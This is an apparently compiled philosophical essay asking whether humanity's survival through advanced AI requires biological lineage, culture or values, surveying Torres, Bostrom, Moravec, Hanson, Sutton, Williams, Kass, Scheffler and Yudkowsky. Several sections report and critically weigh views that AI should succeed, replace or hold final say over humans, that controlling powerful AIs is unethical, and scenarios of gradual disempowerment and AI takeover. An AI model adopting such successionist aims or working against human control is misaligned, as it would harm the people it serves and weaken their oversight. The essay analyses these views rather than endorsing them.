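# What must continue for humanity to survive AI: biological lineage, culture or values?

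## Three meanings of human survival

Human survival ordinarily means that human beings continue to exist. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) complicates that meaning because machines may one day replace, absorb or outlive people while preserving much of what people have learned, made and cared about. Some writers would regard such a future as the next stage of humanity, and others as its end.

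The question is fairly new. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, the philosopher Émile P. Torres (2025) writes that before the nineteenth century almost no one in the West believed that humans could go extinct. Educated people saw nature as a Great Chain of Being, a perfect order that could not lose a link, and Christians expected the end of the world to lead to eternal life. Georges Cuvier and others discredited the Chain in the early 1800s, but philosophers have only developed the ethics of human extinction into a field in the past 20 years or so.

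The roboticist Hans Moravec, the economist Robin Hanson and the computer scientist Richard Sutton treat AI successors as humanity's offspring. Biological humanists reply that human beings must continue to exist, and a third group cares most about the survival of human values. These groups use different tests for whether humanity has survived.

### Lineage, culture and values

Under the lineage criterion, humanity survives only if biological humans or their biological descendants go on living. Under the culture criterion, humanity survives if any beings, whatever they are made of, carry on and develop what humans have learned and made. Under the values criterion, humanity survives, in the sense that matters, if what humans care about, or would care about on reflection, shapes the future.

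Biological lineage, culture and values usually continue together, but they can separate. Suppose a family has built wooden boats for a century and has always refused to sell a boat its own members would not take to sea. If the grandchildren sell the yard and go into property, cutting every corner they can, the bloodline continues without the trade or the principle. If the last builder is childless and leaves the yard to an apprentice who builds the same hulls from the same drawings with cheaper fastenings, only the trade continues. If the apprentice instead gives up boats and opens a garage, where she lets no car leave unless she would drive her own children in it, only the principle continues. A genealogist, a museum curator and the founder could agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether the family had survived.

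In the lineage criterion, "only if" makes living human descendants a necessary condition, so someone who accepts that criterion can still hold that survival requires more. The culture and values criteria give sufficient conditions. The phrase "on reflection" allows for the possibility that people's present values are wrong. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, thinks these values are "no doubt badly mistaken in various ways" but still sees them as perhaps the best foundation for a morally good future.

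Mogensen also explains why biology alone cannot pick the right test. It is hard to say whether Neanderthals or Australopithecines were human, and the far future will bring harder cases. How to draw the line depends on why one wants humanity to continue. If the aim is to conserve something valuable that already exists, descendants should resemble present people in body and mind. Someone who cares instead about the quality of the values that govern the future can accept very strange descendants, provided, in Mogensen's words, that "they become alien for the right reasons". This second view requires scrutiny of how descendants come to differ from us, especially in their values. Mogensen adds that the difficulty mostly disappears over short periods, because the end of *Homo sapiens* would then also be the end of humanity on nearly any definition. This is true only while credible successors are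 a long way off.

### What "extinction" can mean

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, released a one-sentence statement on "the risk of extinction from AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton signed it. Most people take extinction to mean that *Homo sapiens* disappears for good. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) argued that some notable signatories meant something else. The article previewed a finding from Torres's forthcoming history of the subject, *Human Extinction*, that "human extinction" can refer to at least six distinct events. Four of them bear on AI.

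| Kind of extinction | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | *Homo sapiens* dies out forever | The species goes the way of the dodo |
| Final | *Homo sapiens* dies out and has no successors | An asteroid kills everyone before any successor exists |
| Phyletic | *Homo sapiens* becomes a new species | Genetic engineering changes everyone over many generations |
| Normative | Successors exist but lack something they ought to have | Machines without conscious experience replace people |

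One event can be more than one kind of extinction. Torres uses the example of an AI that only wants to make paperclips and kills everyone for the atoms in their bodies. This is terminal extinction because our species is gone. It is not final extinction, because the AI remains and anything that comes after us counts as a successor. It is also normative extinction for anyone who thinks a universe of paperclips lacks what matters.

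Torres has not always used the labels in this way. In a comment on *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Torres included the absence of successors in the definition of *terminal* extinction and described phyletic extinction as *Homo sapiens* becoming a new posthuman species. Rubén Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, an essay on Torres's book, uses "phyletic" more loosely for the end of the species in general. The 2023 wording is the most useful for thinking about AI because it distinguishes the loss of the species from the lack of a successor.

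The definition of normative extinction does not specify which attribute humanity's successors must lack. Torres's example is consciousness, and others would name a certain moral status. A defender of the culture criterion would name human learning, and a defender of the values criterion would name human concerns, so the two can disagree about whether normative extinction has occurred even when they are considering the same successors.

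The species can also outlast what people value in it. Mantella points to the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which *Homo sapiens* survives but "humanity" is gone. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, imagines a virus that takes away everyone's ability to reason. People go on living and reproducing, but without complex language, art or science. She also cites the philosopher Johann Frick's case of successive human generations that each start from scratch, knowing nothing of those before them. If humanity has ended in these cases, it must consist of more than human bodies.

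### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

Much of the research on catastrophic technology defines catastrophe without reference to the human species. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential", which does not mention *Homo sapiens*. He made the omission explicit in a 2013 passage, quoted by Finneron-Burns, where he wrote that a change so great that people no longer belonged to the present species "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and might be very desirable.

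Bostrom's definition differs from the everyday idea of extinction in two ways. If humans died out but intelligent machines that began on Earth carried on, Earth-originating intelligent life would not have been annihilated. Bostrom also counts it as an existential catastrophe if the species survives as a small population living in misery. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, likewise classifies irrecoverable collapse short of extinction, and some dystopias, as existential risks.

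Even if humanity's survival doesn't require the human species, not every intelligent being would count as a continuation of it. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Hilary Greaves considers replacing "human species" with "intelligent and sentient life on Earth". She finds the mention of Earth too narrow, since people or similar successors might thrive on other planets. Yet if life from Earth died out, an unrelated alien civilisation would not make up for it. So a definition that doesn't require biological descent still requires some link of origin, and much of the dispute about AI concerns whether building and training a machine creates the right kind of link.

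Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill have used "human" to mean *Homo sapiens* and any descendants, biological or not, of at least comparable moral status, meaning that they matter morally in their own right at least as much as people do. Torres (2025) points out in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* that, under this definition, an AI far more capable than people could kill all eight billion of them without causing "human extinction", so long as it had the required moral status and counted as a descendant. It would still be a horrible catastrophe, but in Torres's terms more like genocide than omnicide, the murder of everyone. Two people who agree that human extinction must not happen can therefore want opposite things, so Torres calls the statement "I oppose human extinction" meaningless until the speaker has defined the term.

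### Four futures

The criteria are easiest to compare on concrete cases. Four will do, each simplified so that one kind of change stands out.

In Future A, living people gradually merge with machines. Implants first treat illness, then improve memory, then take on a growing share of thinking. Children grow up with more machinery in them than their parents had. After enough generations, little biological tissue remains, though nobody died to make room for a replacement. According to Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Altman has argued that merging with machines is the only way "we" will survive the arrival of superintelligent AI.

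In future B, everyone uploads. Uploading means copying the working structure of a person's brain into a computer that runs it. The uploads remember their earlier lives and have virtual bodies much like their old ones, and eventually the last biological bodies die. Mogensen describes a similar world, long after the original scans, with "billions upon billions" of such minds. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has written that uploads "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but he also warns that they carry risks.

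In Future C, an AI successor takes over humanity's place in the world. This is an AI that was trained on human writing, science and art, not copied from a human brain. The human population dwindles until no one is left, and the AIs continue with mathematics, music and engineering. Nobody is killed or coerced, so the wrong of murder does not affect how we judge the case. The scenario leaves open whether the AIs are conscious and how closely their aims resemble human ones, which may matter a great deal.

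In future D, humans remain numerous and healthy and keep having children, but they have handed over the final say on their future to AI. This arrangement could take many forms. Torres compares people who live on among posthumans to sheep in a pen or dogs in a home. A gentler version would leave daily life, and even most politics, to humans and reserve only the largest decisions for AI.

A person who merges or uploads may see this as carrying on in a new form. Torres draws the line in the same place, between futures that transform human beings and futures in which machines built from scratch displace them "like an invasive species". People who welcome one of these may reject the other. Torres also distinguishes a coexistence view, in which posthumans arrive and ordinary people remain, from a replacement view, in which posthumans take over entirely. Torres doubts that coexistence would last,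 since posthumans would have little reason to spend scarce resources on people who were of no use to them. If that is right, a future that began like D could end like C.

### Prediction, survival and goodness

Torres's doubt about coexistence is a forecast. It could be correct whatever survival means, and someone who accepts it could welcome or dread the outcome. Writers on AI often conflate three questions: whether succession will happen, whether it would count as humanity's survival, and whether it would be good. Torres quotes a view associated with Google co-founder Larry Page, that digital life is "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. "Natural" suggests that this step will happen anyway and "desirable" that it should, but neither word settles whether humanity would survive it.

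Forecasts of AI catastrophe also depend on definitions. Torres cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one chance in ten that unaligned AI will cause an existential catastrophe within a century, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's figure of above 95% for annihilation. The gap partly reflects disagreement about AI, but the two men are also estimating different events. An existential catastrophe need not kill everyone, and Ord includes in "humanity" any new kinds of moral agents that humans might give rise to.

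A future can also be good even if humanity does not survive. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued for replacing humanity with artificial creatures that would have better lives, which he calls engineering our extinction. His argument does not depend on humanity living on in them. Conversely, the human lineage could continue in a future that few people would call good. Finneron-Burns describes a world in which every human being leads a wretched life, perhaps under a totalitarian world government.

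The question of survival still bears on the question of goodness, and how much depends on why extinction would be bad. In *Why prevent human extinction?*, James Fanciullo distinguishes the value of the welfare in future lives from additional values that several theorists attach to the existence of humanity itself. If only welfare counts, happy successors could make up for the loss whether or not anyone calls them human. If humanity has value of its own, it matters a great deal whether the successors continue it.

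None of the three criteria covers a further aim, which is to protect the people now alive from harm. Torres distinguishes Going Extinct, the process by which people die out, from Being Extinct, the condition that follows. If everyone freely decided to have no children, the species would die out over about 120 years, and nobody would have to die early. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity. The survivors of such a war could still carry on the lineage, rebuild much of the culture and hold the same values.

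One person's survival is also separate from humanity's. In 2018 Altman was among 25 people who signed up with Nectome, a company that proposed to preserve their brains, and Torres reports that Altman felt fairly sure minds would be digitised in his lifetime. If the preservation worked, Altman might survive whether or not humanity did.

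## The case for AI as humanity's heirs

Humanity can survive in machines if what must continue is its culture. Moravec reached that conclusion by asking what humans inherit. Hanson later offered a Darwinian argument for treating AIs as descendants, and Sutton has argued that succession by AI is inevitable and that people should welcome it.

### Moravec's genetic takeover

In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec argued that people rely on two inheritances, their DNA and the knowledge they keep outside their genes, "in our nervous systems, libraries, and, most importantly, computers". The second grows much faster. Culture still needs living people to maintain and add to it, but machines do more of that work every year. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next. Moravec called this a "genetic takeover" that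 would leave human DNA "out of a job". The novelist Samuel Butler had suggested in an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper that people were creating their own successors, but he advised destroying the machines.

Culture could outlast biology in this way, but we need a further reason to care more about culture. Moravec's was that when people die, their genes usually live on in children and relatives, while much of what they learned disappears. Minds that could pass on everything they knew would end that loss. This reason will appeal much more to someone who mainly regrets the waste of a lifetime's learning than to someone who wants her grandchildren to live.

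In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) also planned for the people robots would replace. He expected robots to reason like humans by about 2040 and to take over nearly all productive work. Since robots buy very little, money would pile up with the owners of robot firms while everyone else could no longer afford what the robots made. To fund what he called "the long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race", he proposed expanding the American social security system. Governments would tax the firms and pay out the money as pensions, lowering the retirement age until it approached birth.

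Only humans would vote, and laws written into the firms' software would make them want to obey. People could improve their bodies and minds within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up the pension, the vote and the right to live on Earth, in exchange for enough money to settle in space. Moravec called these emigrants "Exes", a name he also gave to company divisions in space whose parent firms had failed. Exes would redesign themselves as they liked and compete for matter and energy, and those that fell behind would probably be absorbed by their neighbours. He thought this might routinely happen to humans who left Earth too late.

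In this plan the human lineage continues on Earth, at least for a while, because humans keep control of the faster and stronger machines that feed them. Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build them to enjoy it. Hanson and Sutton object to this kind of control.

Moravec left open whether humanity would have produced a successor or transformed itself, and that ambiguity persists. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon Valley dinner whose host, talking about uploading rather than AI successors, told AI researchers that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically.

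### Hanson's argument from descent

Hanson argues in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that AIs are literally humanity's descendants.

1. Evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, even similar ones, and to indulge their descendants, even very different ones.
2. "Descendant" is a term in the general theory of Darwinian selection. It covers any later thing that an earlier thing causes to exist and that inherits its features, with or without DNA.
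3. Culture has driven most human evolution for hundreds of thousands of years, and AIs are now inheriting human culture.
4. Future AIs are therefore our descendants, and people should treat them as such.

The definition in the second step is very broad. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, Hanson counts those pebbles as the kicker's descendants. They are poor descendants because they share almost no features with the kicker and friction soon stops them. A novel is a better descendant, though it can't reproduce without people. It resembles its author in some ways, and it may lead other writers to produce similar books, which makes those books and their writers descendants too.

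Nearly everything has descendants in this sense, so Hanson needs a way to rank them. He writes that the ones most worth indulging inherit more of our features, most need our support, do the least harm to our other descendants, and seem most likely to reproduce and spread in many circumstances. He expects advanced AIs to do well on these tests. His 2023 Quillette essay, *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, lists some of what developers are already passing on to them, including laughter, friendship, music, markets and democracy.

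The second mark may not count in AI's favour for long. Today's systems need people to build and power them, but the takeover Moravec describes begins when machines no longer need that help. A human infant would then need support far more than an AI.

### Value drift

Hanson argues that human descendants may not share today's human values, the same concern many people have about AI successors. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) forecasts an economy run by ems, his word for uploaded minds. Because ems are cheap to copy, competition pushes their wages down to subsistence. Biological humans have a marginal role, retired and living on their investments. Ems begin with the memories of particular people but develop customs that most readers would find strange.

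Hanson warns in the book that descendants will probably differ from us as much as we differ from our ancestors. A reply on the economics site Econlib (2016) objected that human nature looks largely constant, since characters in Shakespeare are at least as believable as those in modern fiction. Both can be true, because a modern reader may understand a Roman slaveholder's motives and still be appalled by him.

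In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, a 2023 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson argued that values would drift even without AI. He assumed that human cultures are very plastic, that they have changed at roughly the pace of economic and technical change, and that this pace is likely to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. People might then live to see human descendants who disagree with them deeply and have more power. Hanson concedes that a single AI that suddenly took over would be less likely than a whole changing society to respect the property of "obsolete humans". People who put values first could treat value drift as a reason to accept AI successors or to resist drift of every kind.

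More recently Hanson has come to see drift as a danger to civilisation, and AI as a possible cure. In *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the world's dominant culture now has too little variety and competition to weed out harmful norms. If birth rates keep falling, he argues, the population will shrink, innovation will stall, and within a few centuries small groups with many children, such as the Amish, will replace today's civilisation. He thinks the most likely way out is to develop AIs or ems within about 70 years. They could multiply so fast that they would have to compete hard to survive, and he expects that competition to produce cultures able to sustain themselves.

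*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, another Overcoming Bias post, adds that voters who would never let capitalism control more of human life might let it control the lives of AIs. One reader replied that Hanson was using "adaptive" in several senses. A culture can be good at spreading itself or at helping its members have children, and an AI can be good at making profits for its owner. An AI's success at making profits need not benefit any human, except perhaps the owner.

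In February 2026 Hanson restated his forecast in *AI is Acceleration*, on Overcoming Bias. He wrote that AIs "will change their priorities, and win conflicts with human ancestors", as later generations generally have, and that preventing this would take unprecedented power over descendants. But in another post on the blog, he asks people to try to save "cherished parts of our culture" from being discarded by successor civilisations. If some inheritances matter more than others, we can't judge whether a successor is good by descent alone.

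### Sutton's four steps

Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial, error and reward. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument for succession. First, no government or organisation gives humanity a unified view, so there is no consensus about how to run the world. Second, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works. Third, they will go beyond the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Sutton concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AIs or to humans augmented by AI.

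The second and third steps are forecasts about research. The first and fourth are about politics and are easier to doubt. Countries have sometimes restrained a technology without a world government. The fourth step also depends on ruling out Moravec's arrangement, in which machines far cleverer than people remain their willing servants. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of a technology opening a door and people deciding whether to go through it. Sutton could reply that someone will always go through if no one is in charge.

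Even if all four steps are right, they establish only who will end up with power, not whether that would be good. Someone predicting nuclear war could equally use the first step, that nobody can organise humanity to choose otherwise. Sutton accepts this distinction between prediction and approval, since he says that succession could turn out well or badly. Some of the people building AI accept it too. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an employee of a large AI lab who saw no alternative to permanent rule by AI but said, "It's not my preferred outcome".

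Sutton therefore gives separate reasons for welcoming succession. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he regards building one as a triumph of that effort. He also asks his listeners to take "the point of view of the universe", in which stars formed from dust, then planets around stars, then life on planets. Designed minds would be the fourth great stage, and Sutton thinks people should be proud to bring it about. Unlike living things, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, designed minds could understand and redesign themselves. Sutton also finds the present world "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change.

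Sutton had also made a moral case at a 2023 conference, which Rifat describes in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. He called it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones, suggested treating some AIs more like citizens than tools, and said that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be unethical. But people can grant an AI rights without making it an heir, just as a country can admit immigrants without asking its existing citizens to step aside.

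Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as something alien and horrifying. Hanson disagrees, and thinks that anyone who denies that AIs are descendants is mistaken. If Sutton is right, the parental comparison can't be used to show that anyone ought to welcome AI.

Patel objected that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, yet people who expected the next generation to be Nazis would hesitate to hand over power. He proposed giving AIs good values, as parents try to do with their children, without planning their whole lives. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to give them and warned against feeling entitled to control the future, but he agreed that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people".

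That condition is hard to reconcile with his first step. If no one can decide for humanity, no one can consent for it either. Individuals could choose to merge with machines, but a person who objected to AI successors would still have to live with them. If enough people refused, Sutton would have to give up either his condition or his claim that succession is inevitable.

Sutton's current research poses a different problem for the view that AIs are heirs. Constantin's *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (2026) reported in July that Sutton was setting out to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, his new company, Oak Lab, wants its systems to learn from their own experience "rather than from us". Sutton told Patel that he expects such systems to overtake those trained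 on human knowledge. If he is right, the most successful AIs may owe little to human culture, which would make them poor heirs by Moravec's standard or Hanson's.

Some writers would accept AI replacing humanity because they value intelligence or complexity wherever it comes from. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber sees AI as a step in the universe's development towards greater complexity. The AI researcher Hugo de Garis calls people "Cosmists" if they would build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction, and the philosopher Nick Land values self-improving intelligence with little regard for human purposes. These views may give a reason to accept replacement, but they don't make it a form of human survival.

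### What follows from descent

Hanson wrote in Quillette that fighting one's descendants because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". A reader of Overcoming Bias asked why anyone should care what natural selection favors. Therapsids, the distant ancestors of mammals, are extinct, but their descendants include mice. The reader saw no reason why a far-sighted therapsid should have cared whether there would be mice in 200 million years.

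Selection helps to explain why parents love their children, but it doesn't follow that people should love whatever selection favours. A man who fathers hundreds of children through a sperm bank is a great evolutionary success, but hardly anyone thinks other men have a duty to copy him. Hanson's point is stronger against people who fear AIs only because they are strange, since an instinct that evolved for dealing with rival groups may be misfiring. But an evolved fondness for descendants may also misfire when people apply it to software.

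In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith interprets Hanson's charge of bias as resting on two factual claims. The first is that AIs are no more likely than future humans to murder people, steal or overthrow governments. The second is that they are no more likely to have values that would make the future worthless. If either claim is false, it is reasonable to fear AIs more than one's own great-grandchildren.

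AIs may also be closer descendants of some people than of others. Jedlička notes that a handful of corporations control leading AI research. Millions of people wrote the text that AI systems learn from, but the companies decide which traits to strengthen in training. Hanson defines descendants by the features they inherit, so by his definition an AI could be a close descendant of its developers and a very distant one of a farmer who has never written anything online.

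Hanson touches on this problem in an analogy about space. He argues that it would be a mistake to stop people from leaving Earth for fear that space dwellers will come to dominate, because no space dwellers exist yet and they too would be our descendants. But he allows that some hostility might make sense for people who expect their personal descendants to be less suited to space. Nearly every parent is in that position if AIs outcompete biological humans.

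An AI that killed humans would do very badly on Hanson's third mark, since people's children are descendants too. But it might do well on the first and fourth by inheriting a great deal of culture and spreading across the galaxy. Hanson doesn't say how much each mark counts. To rule out such an AI as a worthy heir, he would have to say that no amount of spreading makes up for killing the other heirs.

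He does not expect it to come to that. Replying to readers on his blog, he pointed out that industrial societies have not exterminated traditional farmers, and that farmers did not exterminate all foragers. One reader answered that foragers survived mainly where farmers could not easily reach them or had little use for the land. Human survival in a few such refuges would satisfy the lineage criterion, but most parents would want better for their children.

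### When culture no longer needs people

Moravec and Hanson both expect culture to do well without human bodies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that culture has benefited people partly because it could not spread without them. In their account, ideas and customs compete to spread. Those that helped people, such as useful crafts or ways of settling disputes, often spread because the communities that adopted them flourished. Very harmful ones tended to disappear along with the communities they ruined.

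*Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies* (Kulveit, 2026) recounts how, in 1856, a young woman among the Xhosa of southern Africa prophesied that if her people killed their cattle and destroyed their grain, their ancestors would return and drive out the British. The Xhosa killed about 400,000 cattle, and some 40,000 people starved. The belief did not outlast the disaster. Kulveit compares such ideas to a virus, which spreads poorly if it kills its hosts too quickly. But a virus that lives mainly in one species can keep spreading no matter how deadly it is to another. Ideas that spread mainly between AIs would likewise not depend on humans staying alive.

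*Gradual Disempowerment* describes an early and fairly harmless case of culture passing through machines. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers reported on them, and the coverage entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour even in other companies' models.

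At first, human culture might flourish while losing influence, as many Indigenous cultures in North America have done. Later, AIs might make culture mostly for one another and change it too quickly for people to follow. This is awkward for the culture criterion, because humanity would count as surviving even if living people could neither understand that culture nor benefit from it.

The same reasoning casts doubt on Moravec's pensions. As Kulveit and colleagues point out, states have had to take some account of their citizens because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies would have much less reason to. Moravec relied on voters to protect their retirement, but they would have little economic power, and the companies could use their wealth to influence policy and public opinion.

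One reader of Kulveit's essay objected that most of the world's ideas already spread without help from the Xhosa, who still number more than nine million. Another asked why ideas that don't need people should be hostile to them rather than indifferent. The Xhosa comparison is weaker than it looks, because the Xhosa live among other human beings, whose cultures still depend on human life. Even indifference could do great harm if AIs and people needed the same land and energy.

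In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Kulveit argues that beliefs in AI succession can spread because they present humanity's replacement as heroic or inevitable, which relieves the distress of thinking about AI risk. This might explain why people hold these beliefs, but it doesn't show that they are false.

Jedlička objects that people in *Gradual Disempowerment* hardly fight back. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and none represents the strikes, political movements or backlash that major technological changes tend to provoke. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that resistance in one area would meet pressure from the others, since economic losses also weaken people politically and culturally. Jedlička thinks the mere expectation of superhuman AI may set off serious conflict early.

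## The case for keeping human beings, and the case for keeping human values

Elon Musk says he helped found OpenAI because his friend Larry Page, the Google co-founder, did not mind the idea of machines replacing people. In April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk said he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that Page thought this would be fine so long as AI survived, and that Page then called him a "speciesist". Speciesism means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. Philosophers usually use the term to criticise how people treat animals, but Page meant favouring humans over the digital life of the future, as Roytburg (2026) explains in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*.

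Musk is the source for the remark about extinction, but there is other evidence of Page's general outlook. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* cites the book *Life 3.0*, in which Page argues that it would be wrong to restrain digital minds.

The charge of speciesism is weak against someone who fears that AI will kill everyone, because a person who gave human and machine interests equal weight would still condemn killing eight billion people. The charge is stronger against someone who objects to Future C, in which the human population dwindles without violence and AIs carry on.

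Musk has moved closer to Page. Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man* recounts that he wrote in 2014, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. By April 2025 he thought this increasingly looked like humanity's role. He gave the idea a happier meaning in October 2026, when, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he said that humanity's success could involve spreading superintelligence beyond Earth. He still warns about the risks.

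Peter Thiel, another prominent technology investor, also seems unsure how much the human species matters. *In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity* (Wright, 2026) describes a 2025 interview in which Thiel, asked whether the human race should survive, paused for several moments before saying yes. Most people would say yes sooner, though they might struggle to explain why.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

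In *The Human Prejudice*, an essay published in 2006, after his death, the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people who put humans first need only claim that humans are important to us. Sutton asks people to take the point of view of the universe, but Williams denied that the universe has one. If he was right, human beings are neither important nor unimportant in the scheme of things.

A racist could say the same about his race. Williams replied that the two attitudes work differently. When racists had to justify themselves, they rarely stopped at "he's black", but added false claims about intelligence or character. People accept "it's a human being" as a reason without any such addition. When we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help before we know anything else about them. Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, would judge how serious it is to kill a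 creature by its own characteristics, such as self-awareness, and would check them case by case.

Williams then imagined aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and much better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much cultural independence leads to conflict, so they propose to manage us and painlessly remove our prejudices, along with some of our customs. Some humans would collaborate and others would resist. Williams asked whether opponents of speciesism would have to collaborate on principle, and not merely because resistance was hopeless. He next imagined that the aliens concluded, after fair and careful study, that this part of the universe would never improve until humans were gone. Someone who had given up all loyalty to the species could not rule out that wanting to live was just another selfish prejudice. Williams wrote that the only question left then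 seems to be "Which side are you on?"

Singer answered that people ask this question in wars and ethnic conflicts to silence anyone who wonders what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever find it necessary to remove our species, but if one did, he would side with the judge. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, Christopher Grau's defence of Williams, lists further objections from Julian Savulescu, a philosopher who favours human enhancement. Savulescu thinks that Williams underestimates how much speciesism resembles racism and sexism, and ignores how arbitrary species membership is. He also thinks that Williams relies on a disputed theory that people have a reason to act only if it connects with something they already care about. If that theory is true, Williams has little to say to Page, who does not seem to feel loyalty to our species.

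Williams did not claim that species loyalty outweighs everything else. He accepted that group loyalties often come with lies and violence, and that critics of speciesism are often right about how people treat particular animals. On his account, people can reasonably want human beings to continue without first proving that they are better than their replacements. His essay is less helpful for deciding who belongs to the group. He compared species loyalty to Basque separatism, and separatists can disagree about whether an immigrant's child who grew up speaking Basque is Basque. Unlike the aliens in his essay, AIs have learned from human writing, and Hanson would count them among us. Anyone who wants to exclude them needs to say what human beings have that AIs lack.

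### Human nature

In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), a book mainly about biotechnology, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama tried to identify what in a person still deserves a minimum of respect once accidental traits such as looks, class and talent are stripped away. He called it Factor X. He thought it came from the way reason, language, emotion and other capacities combine in a whole human being, not from any one of them. He feared that engineers who altered one part would upset the rest and undermine the basis of equal rights.

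This answer is open to two objections. If Factor X is a combination of capacities, a machine that had all of them would seem to have Factor X. If only members of our species can have it, we need to know why human genes deserve respect when the capacities they produce do not. Bostrom argued in 2005 that posthumans could have dignity too, and that recognising theirs would not diminish ours.

Leon Kass, a physician and bioethicist, gave more weight to the body and to death. He argued that people take life seriously because their days are limited. He doubted that professional tennis players given 20 more years of life would enjoy playing 25 percent more tennis, and he thought that beings who could not die could never show the nobility of giving their lives for someone else. On this view, much of what people admire in one another belongs to creatures who are born helpless, need food and one another,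 grow old and make room for their children. An AI that had read every book on grief would still not have lived the kind of life that led people to write them.

Kass's argument may also imply that vaccines and clean water made life less serious by giving people decades more of it, yet few of those people feel that it has become so. An engineer could also build an AI that wore out and died. But Kass exposes a weakness in Hanson's ranking of descendants, because a person who agreed with Kass would say that AIs inherit the wrong features.

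Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, rejected the family comparison in his 2000 *Wired* article *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, predicting that "the robots would in no sense be our children". He was writing about people who hoped to download their own minds into machines, so he would presumably have been even less willing to call an AI successor a child. Joy did not argue for his prediction at length, but Kass's account of bodily life is one possible argument for it.

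### The people who come after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers a reason to want successors that does not depend on human nature. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to suppose they will live to a normal age but a collision will destroy the Earth 30 days after they die. He also borrows the premise of P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people have become infertile. Nobody dies early in the second case, yet Scheffler thinks many people would lose confidence in what they were doing. A researcher might see little point in starting to look for a cancer cure that would take 60 years to find. He thinks even some pursuits with no obvious future goal, such as reading or music, might come to seem hollow. If he is right, much of the value of what we do now depends on strangers who do not yet exist.

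AIs might take the place of those strangers for some projects but not others. Suppose scientists told the infertile population that machines would maintain the libraries and continue the research. A mathematician with an unfinished proof might be greatly relieved, but the cancer researcher would still have no patients to help. A couple restoring a farmhouse for their grandchildren would gain little from knowing that a machine might find the house interesting. People who keep up a religion or a language usually want someone to live by it or speak it.

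AIs could therefore fill part of the role, and more of it for some people than for others. Scheffler's argument rests on a conjecture about how people would feel, and feelings can change. Sutton hopes that people will come to see AIs as their offspring. If they did, the thought of AI successors might support their projects much as the thought of grandchildren does now. Until then, Scheffler's argument gives people alive today a reason to oppose a plan that would leave only machines, even if the plan harmed nobody.

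### The fragility of value

Someone can reject species loyalty altogether and still object to most AI successors, as Yudkowsky does. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it are inherited in detail from human morals and "metamorals", the standards by which people criticise and revise their morals.

Yudkowsky argues that human value has many parts, and that losing even one may ruin the whole. A powerful mind that shared every human value except boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over, could find the single best experience and replay it until the end of time. Another mind might want the feelings people enjoy but not care whether anything real lay behind them. It would feel that it had made a discovery or helped a friend without having done either. Yudkowsky thinks that any one of several different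 losses would be fatal, but not that every loss would be.

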